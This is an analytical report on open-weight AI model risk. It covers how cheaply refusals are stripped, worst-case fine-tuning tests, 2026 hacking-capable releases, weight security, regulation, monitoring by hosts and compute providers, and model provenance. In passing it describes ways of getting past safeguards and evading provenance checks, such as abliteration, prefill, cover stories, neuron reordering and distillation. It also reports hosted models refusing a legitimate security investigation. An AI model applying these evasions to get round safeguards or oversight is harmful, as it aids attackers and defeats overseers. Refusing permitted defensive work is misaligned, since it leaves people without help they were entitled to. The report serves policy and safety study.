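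Computing power is not much of a barrier, since it costs under $100 for models of this size. Skill in training models isn't much of one either, because O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands. They hope that good training data will be harder to get. The biology documents and exam questions that many researchers use cost more than $200,000 to produce, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate that an adversary could need tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert help to collect good data.

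That estimate may be too high. The $200,000 covered the exams as well as the training documents, and those documents were biology papers, which an adversary can find rather than write. For protein models, Maiwald and colleagues say that most of the relevant data is already public. But these experiments used fairly harmless papers as a substitute for dangerous material. Instructions that would really help someone build a weapon are scarcer, and some practical knowledge may not be written down anywhere.

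Restricting access to the most dangerous data could therefore make a filter harder to undo. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for this. When they filtered out only some families of viruses, the model's performance fell mainly on those families, so training on related viruses had not made up for the missing data.

An adversary who has taught a model virology also needs someone who knows enough virology to tell whether its answers are right. Removing refusals doesn't require this expertise, because anyone can see at once whether the model complies. The requirement is hardest to meet for novices, who are also the people a knowledgeable model would otherwise help most.

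But an adversary can also get the knowledge elsewhere, by putting the relevant papers in the prompt, hiring an expert, or downloading a different model. If an unfiltered model of similar ability is available, removing its refusals takes far less work than teaching a filtered model the missing knowledge, and the filter protects only against people who don't know about the alternative. One developer's filtering is therefore most useful when its model is more capable than any other that people can download, or when other developers filter the same subjects.

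## Deciding whether and how to release a model

Developers publish refusal rates for the version of an open-weight model that they release, but an adversary can replace that version with a modified one within days. A developer who wants to publish weights therefore has to judge the model by what someone else could turn it into.

Let $W$ be the dangerous capability of the worst version that a plausible adversary could make from the weights, and $E$ the most that the same adversary could already get from other models. The absolute risk of publishing depends on $W$. The marginal risk, which is the risk that this release adds, depends on

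$$W - E.$$

The released model's refusal rate affects neither risk. Much of the argument over open weights is about which of the two risks the release decision should be based on, and how large $E$ is.

Developers also have to decide before they know $W$ precisely. Nobody can recall published weights, so that uncertainty should count more against publishing a model than against hosting it.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

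Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. The researchers imagined an adversary who couldn't train such a model from scratch but had technical expertise, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, which is far more than anyone needs to remove refusals.

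They first used training by reward to remove the refusals. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its ability to answer science questions. They then trained it further in two dangerous fields, biology and hacking. For biology, the model practiced searching the web and answering specialist questions, including finding errors in laboratory procedures. For hacking, it practiced on 264 competition puzzles that require breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

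OpenAI wanted to know whether the result would reach the level of danger that its own rules call High. In biology, that means giving a novice meaningful help toward creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had placed below High, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

| Tests | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning, against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
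|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's own | One point ahead on one test, behind on the others | Usually the best, often by a small margin |
| Biology, run with the nonprofit SecureBio | About equal | About 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek-R1 |
| Hacking | Behind, except where every model scored zero | Not compared |

The released model scored zero on one of the biology tests because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version beat the human experts' score of about 20%. But even the fine-tuned version fell well short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

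The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. The model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and it mostly failed for general reasons such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. An adversary could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would probably attract attention by making them against a live system.

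OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed this work and concluded that the model didn't reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Both findings, a low enough $W$ and a small $W - E$, contributed to the decision to publish.

A worst-case test can only find the capabilities that the testers manage to elicit. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little training data, gave the model simple tools and did not try to restore the biology content that OpenAI had filtered out. They also did not fine-tune the rival models, but this errs on the side of caution because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

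GLM-5.3 suggests that a worst-case test can also greatly underestimate what an adversary could achieve. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), Zhipu improved the model's coding and its work on long tasks solely by training GLM-5.2 further. 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) that Japan's AI Safety Institute then rated GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code at more than twice its predecessor's. The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so a government or a rival company could have attempted the same training. Few criminals could have, but a worst-case test of GLM-5.2 with a modest budget would have missed more than half of what further training could achieve.

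A separate problem with relying on marginal risk, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, is that small increases can add up to serious danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model becomes seriously dangerous at a score of 100, the best open-weight model scores 70, and each new release adds 5. The sixth release reaches 100, yet no developer added more than 5. If each developer looks only at $W - E$, all six will publish. A developer therefore also needs a limit on $W$, and has to be willing to withhold a model that reaches it even when a competitor is only slightly behind.

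### Three releases from 2026

Anthropic, Zhipu and Moonshot all released models with strong hacking abilities in the summer of 2026, and each handled the danger differently.

Anthropic sells one model under two names. General users get Fable 5, which passes higher-risk requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic expected Fable's safeguards to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers get Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as "the same underlying model" with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic can lift the safeguards one subject at a time. VKTR reported that it planned to give some biomedical researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the hacking ones.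 Anthropic kept both names for version 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and for version 5.2 in November.

If the vetting works, this spares honest experts from a safeguard meant for unvetted users. VKTR also carried a report that an unauthorized group had accessed Anthropic's most dangerous model days after its launch. If such a group can only send queries, Anthropic can block it after noticing the intrusion.

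Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws, then held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners could use the model in the meantime, and that Zhipu offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Zhipu said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. It acknowledged that it would lose control over how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once it released the weights.

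Casper and colleagues recommend this kind of staged release because it lets a developer spot unexpected uses and change its plans while it still can. But two weeks is very little time for maintainers to confirm each reported flaw, write a fix and get people to install it. Whatever Zhipu did to the model's own safeguards in that time did not stop Anthropic from later getting past them in most of its trials and removing them completely for about $4,400.

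Adversaries largely didn't need to remove safety behavior from Moonshot's Kimi K3 to use it for hacking. The company offered it as a hosted model on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop or carry out attacks. Similarly, GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI set it to work on ten attack-building tasks without openly malicious framing, though it refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, with or without a published jailbreak. An evaluator who tested only those 30 requests would have thought the model well protected.

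| Release | What an adversary has to do to use the model for hacking | When the developer can still withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Keep finding bypasses, deceive the vetting process or steal the weights | At any time |
| GLM-5.3 | Use a cover story, prefill, or strip a downloaded copy | During the two-week delay |
| Kimi K3 | Ask | Before the weights go out |

### How far behind the open models are

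Anthropic's arrangement protects the public only until an open-weight model has the same capabilities. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how long that takes by finding which earlier hosted model each open-weight model matched. CAISI used a similar method on GLM-5.2.

| Open-weight model | Tests | Comparable hosted model | Lag |
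|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |

UK AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag for long attacks is less certain because it is based on fewer tests. A model can also stall in a long attack because it loses track of its plan, even if it has the necessary hacking skills.

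Kimi K3 then moved ahead of GLM-5.2. In an attack on a simulated company network, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten tries. But when tested on 41 known flaws in Chrome's code, it never managed to run an attacker's own program on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best models did so with 20 of the flaws.

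UK AISI had warned that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview within months. Vonk also reports that in Anthropic's test of 100 tasks that required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded on none. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, Irregular's best result for an open model.

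Unlike OpenAI's tests, these government assessments don't measure the worst case. UK AISI did not try to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI switched off the outside safeguards on the American models it tested for ability, but it tested no model with its built-in refusals removed. It calls its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model. The tests on simulated networks, however, overstate what the models could do in a real attack, because those networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

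Restricting hosted models is useful if defenders use the four months before open models catch up. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models have caught up enough that such restrictions no longer matter much. But Fasano and colleagues report that the organizations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The benefit depends on how many of those vulnerabilities people had fixed by the time GLM-5.3 appeared.

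### Has GLM-5.3 made things worse?

Fasano and colleagues assess that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the hacking ability available to malicious people. In early October, more than a month after Zhipu published the weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed and doubted that this had led to much harm. He also wrote that if Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no collapse. He argued that the predictions of disaster were testable and were failing.

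Later that month, developers disclosed a series of critical flaws in widely used software, and attackers hit the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but wrote that he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He still had a good point that turning a flaw into a crime takes more work. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to put such a page online, bring victims to it and use the stolen files.

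The best official evidence on the other side came in November. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in attacks since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they weren't new types of attack, and the agency said good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

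This supports part of each position. Attackers do use open models, and the rise began soon after GLM-5.3 came out. But the agency did not attribute the rise to GLM-5.3 or to models with their refusals removed, and some of these attackers were buying access to models run by others. If the attackers using open models could have switched to resold access at a similar price, $E$ was already high and the open models added little. Open models may matter most because of their price. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone who attacks thousands of targets will care about that difference even if the cheaper model is no more skilled.

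Lambert's argument from the lack of public evidence is also weaker than it looks. A criminal who runs a model privately leaves no provider logs to search, and the victim usually sees only the attack. A few cases still come to light, such as an automated attack on Taiwan's government that, Axios mentions, researchers at the firm Dream traced to open-source AI agents. But known cases undercount the total by an unknown amount, and a general rise in attacks could have several causes. The dispute is about how many attacks would have happened without open models, and neither side has an estimate of that number.

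Defenders also use open-weight models. Axios reports that when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in by OpenAI's models, American hosted models refused to help because their safeguards treated the work as dangerous. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so it didn't have to send sensitive records to another company. Open weights have other benefits, according to UK AISI, because users can adapt a model to their own task and no provider can change or withdraw it. Without access to model weights, Arditi and colleagues couldn't have located the refusal direction, and outside researchers couldn't have discovered how little protection TAR and SEAM give against other attacks.

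These benefits are a reason to publish many models, but they don't all require publishing the most capable one immediately. A researcher studying how refusals work can usually use a year-old model. A company defending itself against current attacks may need a current model, but it could also get one through a vetted program like Anthropic's if it qualifies and the program actually lifts the safeguards for its kind of work.

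American AI companies have money at stake in this argument as well as safety concerns. Lawfare cites an Axios source close to the Trump administration who said that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies lobby the administration to ban open-weight models.

### Keeping the weights secret

Every safeguard on a hosted model depends on the adversary not having the weights. For example, Fable and Mythos share one underlying model and differ in the safeguards that Anthropic applies, so a thief who copied the weights of one would have both.

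The most widely used scale for protection against theft comes from the research organization RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the strongest thief each should stop.

| Level | Thief it should stop | Resources of the thief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
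| 3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

They judged that no company could reach the fifth level at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Companies have aimed for lower levels of security. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* describes how Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company.

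A thief has to pay both to get the weights and to remove the safety behavior. If the theft costs $1 million and the removal costs $4,400, as it did for GLM-5.3, the theft accounts for more than 99% of the total. Making removal ten times as expensive would add about $40,000, or 4%, to the total. Moving from the third security level to the fourth could make the theft ten times as expensive. A company that hosts its models will therefore usually get more protection from guarding the weights than from making the safety behavior harder to remove.

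A company also can't treat $W$ as irrelevant just because it doesn't release the weights. If a state could steal the model, the company should know what the model would do without refusals, and it can find out with the malicious fine-tuning that OpenAI used on gpt-oss.

### What the law asks of developers and modifiers

The EU's AI Act doesn't prohibit anyone from publishing weights. It requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source license, with its weights public, is exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations, and the European Commission can also designate models below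 that threshold.

Developers of these models must test them (including with adversarial methods), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Developers who publish the weights still have these duties, although protection against theft then has little purpose. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

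Someone who modifies another developer's model can take on the same duties, but only after a very large modification. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the line at a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model at the $10^{25}$ threshold, that is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ calculations. Anthropic's removal of GLM-5.3's refusals took 2,200 GPU-hours. At a generous $10^{15}$ calculations per second, that comes to

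$$2{,}200 \times 3{,}600 \times 10^{15} \approx 8 \times 10^{21},$$

roughly 400 times too little. The rule makes sense for a small business that adapts a model to its own needs, but it also leaves out nearly everyone who strips one.

Three US states have laws aimed at the largest developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the audit rule.

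| State | In force from | Notable duties |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

California's law applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. It defines deployment to include making a model available for others to copy and modify, so it covers open-weight releases. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York uses the same revenue threshold. The published framework must also explain how the company protects unreleased weights from theft.

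Zhipu may fall outside those main duties. CAISI puts its 2025 revenue at $105 million. That revenue has doubled every year since 2022, but even if it doubles again in 2026, it will be well under the threshold. A company's revenue is a poor guide to the danger of a model that anyone can download for free. People who modify an open model are even further below the limits, because California's law counts the computing that a developer has used itself. Ordinary criminal law still applies to them if they use the modified model to break into computers.

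Axios reported in the summer that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. Any rule would be easiest to enforce before a company publishes the weights, because regulators cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

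## Monitoring at each level of access

When training and regulation fail to prevent misuse, the remaining hope is that someone notices it. An adversary usually has to get something from other people, such as a model, a rented server or a laboratory supply, and the provider can see part of what the adversary is doing.

| Observer | What they can see | What the adversary needs from them | How the adversary avoids them |
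|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a hosted model | Queries, answers, accounts, payments, training files | Access to the model | Run an open-weight model |
| Model-hosting site | Uploads, descriptions, download counts | A copy of the weights | Get the copy from someone else |
| Computing provider | The customer, the number of chips, the length of the rental, network traffic | Compute | Use a small model or their own hardware |
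| Supplier or target outside AI | Orders for materials, attempts to break in | Materials or a victim | Find a supplier or target that doesn't check |

### Companies that run models

The provider of a hosted model can see the most about how it is used, and can follow an account over time. One question about a toxin could come from a student, but a month of questions from the same account may reveal a project. Resellers make this tracking harder, because the provider sees the reseller's account and not the person behind the queries.

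Monitoring can continue after a developer publishes a model's weights, because many people use open-weight models through companies that run them on their own servers and charge for each query. Such a company can read the queries, as the original developer could, and can refuse to offer versions with the safety behavior removed. But the developer has no say in whether it does either. All of this monitoring ends once the adversary runs the model on a machine they own or rent.

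### The Hugging Face investigation

Most people get open weights from a hosting site, and the largest reported concentration of stripped models is at Hugging Face. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in the publication Transformer in November that the site had hosted more than 6,500 models in July with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored".

That figure counts labels, so it only roughly measures the danger. It can include weak models, copies of the same model, and models that still refuse after a clumsy edit. It leaves out any stripped model whose uploader didn't use the tags.

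Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. In early October the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had openly marketed for offensive hacking. The same uploader still had other stripped models on the site, including another version of GLM-5.3 that refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. Other uploaders also advertised models for attacks, and one said its GLM-5.3 derivative had produced working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and not the others.

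Part of the difficulty is that the policy concerns what a model is *designed* for. Removing refusals makes a model more useful to a criminal without making it a hacking tool by design, and an uploader can disguise a hacking tool by rewriting its description. A rule based on how a model behaves in tests would be harder to evade, but it would also catch thousands of models whose users mean no harm.

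Critics object mainly to the scale of distribution. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, called the site "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepted that determined criminals could strip the safeguards from a model themselves, but saw a difference between that and handing out stripped models to everyone. It supports his point that once one copy is published, later users need neither the money nor the skill to make their own. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, complained that capabilities close to the frontier are now available to anyone "with no guardrails". He has a commercial interest in the warning because CrowdStrike sells protection against cyberattacks.

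People who publish removal tools reply that a model without refusals isn't necessarily meant for crime. One developer told Stokel-Walker that removal just turns a model into "an answering machine". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the investigation, adds that the same developer attributes most of the demand to legitimate research. That may be true, but download counts don't show why people wanted the model. Woodward himself agreed that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thought the possible benefits were too small to justify the risk, especially since publishers lose control of a model once they release it.

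Andrew Arditi, whose research on the refusal direction made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He wants researchers to look for a middle ground between models that only their developers control and models with almost no restrictions, so that people could adapt a model to their needs without removing every safeguard. Such a model would meet some of the legitimate demand but would not affect the copies already in circulation.

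### What a hosting site could do

A hosting site could concentrate on the most capable models. An old 8-billion-weight model without refusals adds little to what people can already get, whereas a copy of the strongest open-weight model without refusals might add a lot. Few models are that strong, so a site could feasibly test each modified version for refusals and hacking ability. It could then ask downloaders for proof of identity or a professional reason. The October uploader's remaining GLM-5.3 version requires people to accept conditions before they can reach its files, but accepting them doesn't verify who someone is or why they want the model.

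Removing a model from one site may only move it to another. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people, after pressure from its payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users then organized to archive the models by downloading them and uploading them to Hugging Face. Civitai had announced the change in advance and given the original uploaders a short time before it deleted the files, which also gave everyone else time to copy them.

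The episode is evidence against relying on a single host, but a takedown can still be worthwhile. Someone who has to search obscure sites for models stripped of their safety behavior finds fewer of them and has less information about which ones still work well. This hinders amateurs more than organized criminal groups.

Commercial interests may also affect how strict Hugging Face, the largest host, becomes. Stokel-Walker writes that Hugging Face's policy has become a more pressing question because Nvidia bought the company. Nvidia's customers include the people who run open models.

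### Companies that rent out computing power

An adversary who already has the weights may still need to rent GPUs. The provider knows who pays, how many GPUs they use and for how long. It usually doesn't know what the customer is computing, and honest customers have good reasons to keep that private.

A monitor can learn little from the size of a job. The last row of this table assumes $10^{25}$ calculations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and a generous $10^{15}$ calculations per second for each GPU.

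| Job | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the refusals out of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 | 0.75 |
| Abliterating GLM-5.3, Anthropic's first attempt | 2,200 |
| Renting one eight-GPU server for a month, for any purpose | 5,760 |
| Training a model at the EU threshold | about 2,800,000 |

The most expensive removal whose price is public used less than a thousandth of the computing in that last row, and less than half of what one server supplies in a month. Someone who removes refusals may use the same techniques as a company that fine-tunes a customer-service model, and a similar amount of computing. Abliteration is even less conspicuous because it involves no training. It looks to a computing provider like a customer running a model on a batch of requests.

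Suppose a provider nevertheless built a detector that caught 90% of removals and wrongly flagged only 1% of other jobs. If 100 of its million jobs in a month were removals, the detector would flag 90 of them along with about 10,000 innocent jobs. The chance that a flagged job was really a removal would be

$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%.$$

These numbers are invented, but a provider with any realistic mix of customers would face the same problem. It would have to investigate over a hundred customers to find one removal, and the customer responsible might be a safety researcher.

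Running a very large model is easier to notice. The adversary needs a multi-GPU server for as long as they use the model, and a campaign against thousands of targets might need many servers for months. Relatively few customers rent on that scale, and most that do are businesses with a product. A provider would therefore have reason to question a new customer who has no visible business, uses an untraceable payment method and runs a large server day and night. Even then, the provider couldn't tell from the hardware whether the model would refuse harmful requests.

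Network traffic may be more revealing than chip use. When a server probes thousands of strangers' computers, the owners complain, and the server's provider can trace the complaints to an account. An attacker can avoid this by keeping the model on one rented server and launching the attacks from other machines, including ones they have already broken into.

None of this monitoring touches someone with a small stripped model on a laptop.

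### The US rule on remote access to chips

A US rule on rented computing power took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, issued it. BIS had said in 2009 and 2014 that its rules didn't cover providing computing power over the internet, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that couldn't import an advanced chip could therefore rent one in a third country. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to close that route.

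Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that the rule requires a license from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that they will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. Data centers that share their work over a network count together. A data center that was already serving such customers above the threshold has 90 days to get a license.

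According to TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers*, the threshold equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about 15,800 units each. An eight-GPU server of that type comes to

$$\frac{8 \times 15{,}800}{12{,}000{,}000} \approx 1\%$$

of the threshold. If the work divided perfectly among 750 chips, they could supply the 2,200 GPU-hours for stripping GLM-5.3 in about three hours. Removal therefore falls far below anything the rule would catch.

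The rule also depends on where a customer is headquartered, not on what the customer does. A criminal group elsewhere can rent any amount of computing power without triggering it, while a supplier needs a license to serve a Chinese company above the threshold, even for harmless work. The only exemption is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers. The rule does not require anyone to look for modified models.

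The rule could still have two indirect effects. Data center operators now have to find out who owns their customers and how much computing each one uses, and those records could help a later criminal investigation. The rule might also slow the Chinese companies that make the strongest open-weight models, which would delay the release of the next model whose safety behavior anyone can remove.

Both effects depend on how well the rule works. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China despite earlier controls. Part of the evidence is that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China, though this includes ordinary servers that need no license. The paper also notes that a Chinese company can legally build a data center in the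 United States and use it from abroad.

The rule formally deletes an export category for AI model weights that dated from January 2025. This changes little in practice, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the regulation that created the category.

### Tracing a modified model to its source

Investigators who find an unlabeled model on a seized computer need to work out which original model it came from. So does a hosting site that wants to know whether a new upload is a renamed copy of a model it removed. Casper and colleagues list provenance and forensics, the study of where models come from and how people use them, among the open technical problems for open-weight models.

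If investigators have the file, they can compare its weights with those of known models. An exact digital fingerprint of the file is useless here, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. A measure of similarity works better. For original weights $\theta$ and modified weights $\theta'$, one such measure is

$$\cos(\theta, \theta') = \frac{\theta \cdot \theta'}{\|\theta\|\,\|\theta'\|}.$$

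The similarity between two models' weights is 1 for identical models and normally close to 0 for models that different developers trained separately. Removing refusals barely lowers it. If a model represents text with lists of 8,192 numbers and its weights are spread evenly across all 8,192 dimensions, removing one direction leaves a similarity of about $\sqrt{1 - 1/8192}$, or 0.9999. Real weights aren't spread so evenly. Light fine-tuning and compression also tend to leave the modified model much closer to its parent than to any other model.

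An adversary can hide a model's origin with little loss to the model's abilities. For example, they can reorder the neurons within each layer and adjust the connections to match. The model then behaves exactly as before, but a simple position-by-position comparison no longer matches up the right weights. Investigators can instead compare properties that don't depend on the order. Longer retraining, or merging the model with others, weakens the evidence further. Distillation removes it altogether because it trains a separate model with its own weights.

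Without the file, investigators must rely on the model's answers. A developer can prepare for this before release by training the model to give an odd reply to an odd question and keeping both secret. This mark may well survive the removal of refusals, which doesn't target it. Heavier fine-tuning can erase it, as can an adversary who learns the question. A developer who claims that the mark is permanent should therefore test it against the same range of edits used to test tamper-resistant safeguards.

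Investigators can also ask the suspect model many harmless questions and compare its answers with those of models it may have been derived from. The adversary wants to keep the model capable, and an edit that preserves nearly all of its abilities probably also preserves many patterns in its answers. The comparison can mislead if one model was trained on another's answers, because the two may then answer similarly without sharing weights.

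Watermarks in the text itself are less dependable. Some developers can make a model favor certain words in a pattern that software can later detect. But if a separate program chooses the words, anyone running the model can replace that program, just as they can switch off a filter.

Even perfect tracing identifies only the model, not the person who used it. If an attack were traced to GLM-5.3, everyone who had downloaded the model would be a suspect. Tracing is more useful when few people have copies. A developer that shares unreleased weights with a handful of partners can mark each copy differently and so identify which partner a leaked copy came from, unless partners compare their copies and remove the differences.

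### Checks that don't depend on the model

Some harms require a step that a model can't carry out alone, or depend on a weakness that other people can fix. Checking that step or fixing that weakness works equally well whether the attacker uses a model whose safety behavior has been removed, a model whose safeguards have been bypassed, or no AI at all.

| Harm | Existing check | What can get past it |
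|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | DNA suppliers screen orders and customers | Suppliers that don't screen, unfamiliar sequences, organisms from other sources |
| Chemical weapons | Controls on certain ingredients | Common chemicals with many legitimate uses |
| Hacking | Software updates and ordinary network security | Flaws nobody has found, devices nobody updates |
| Fraud | Banks' checks on unusual payments | Payments that look normal or that the victim insists on making |
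| Harassment and propaganda | Moderation by online platforms | Private messages, sites that don't moderate |

DNA screening applies to people who want to build a biological agent from DNA they order. Laboratories routinely buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A supplier can compare each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, ask what an unfamiliar customer wants it for, and refuse the order. Even accurate virology advice from a model doesn't get its user past this check. But an adversary needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, and might avoid suppliers by using a laboratory machine that makes DNA.

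Comparing orders with known dangers can also miss new designs. AI tools can propose proteins that do the same job as a known protein but have a quite different sequence, so suppliers have to update their screening to predict what a sequence does. Someone who obtains a dangerous organism from nature or a laboratory freezer may not need to order any DNA.

For hacking, faster patching reduces what an attacker can gain from flaws that are already public. Let $t_a$ be the time an attacker needs to turn an announced flaw into a working attack, and $t_p$ the time a user takes to install the fix, both counted from the announcement. The user is exposed for

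$$\max(0,\; t_p - t_a).$$

In Anthropic's test, the smaller version of GLM-5.3 built one such attack in eight hours. An organization that takes 30 days to install the fix would be exposed for 29 days and 16 hours. A better safeguard that doubled the attacker's time would reduce the exposure by only eight hours, while installing the fix within three days would reduce it by 27 days. However, a hurried update can break the system it is supposed to protect.

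GLM-5.3 has also found flaws that nobody knew about, so no patch existed for them. Defenders can use the same models to look for such flaws first, as the organizations with early access to Mythos Preview did. They then have to get the fixes installed, which may be impossible for old equipment that its maker no longer supports.

Monitors have much less to check when the text itself causes the harm. A model without its safety behavior can write a convincing threat or a thousand versions of a false rumor, and these can reach readers without involving a supplier who could notice the misuse. A platform can remove such messages if it recognizes them, but nobody screens messages sent as printed letters.
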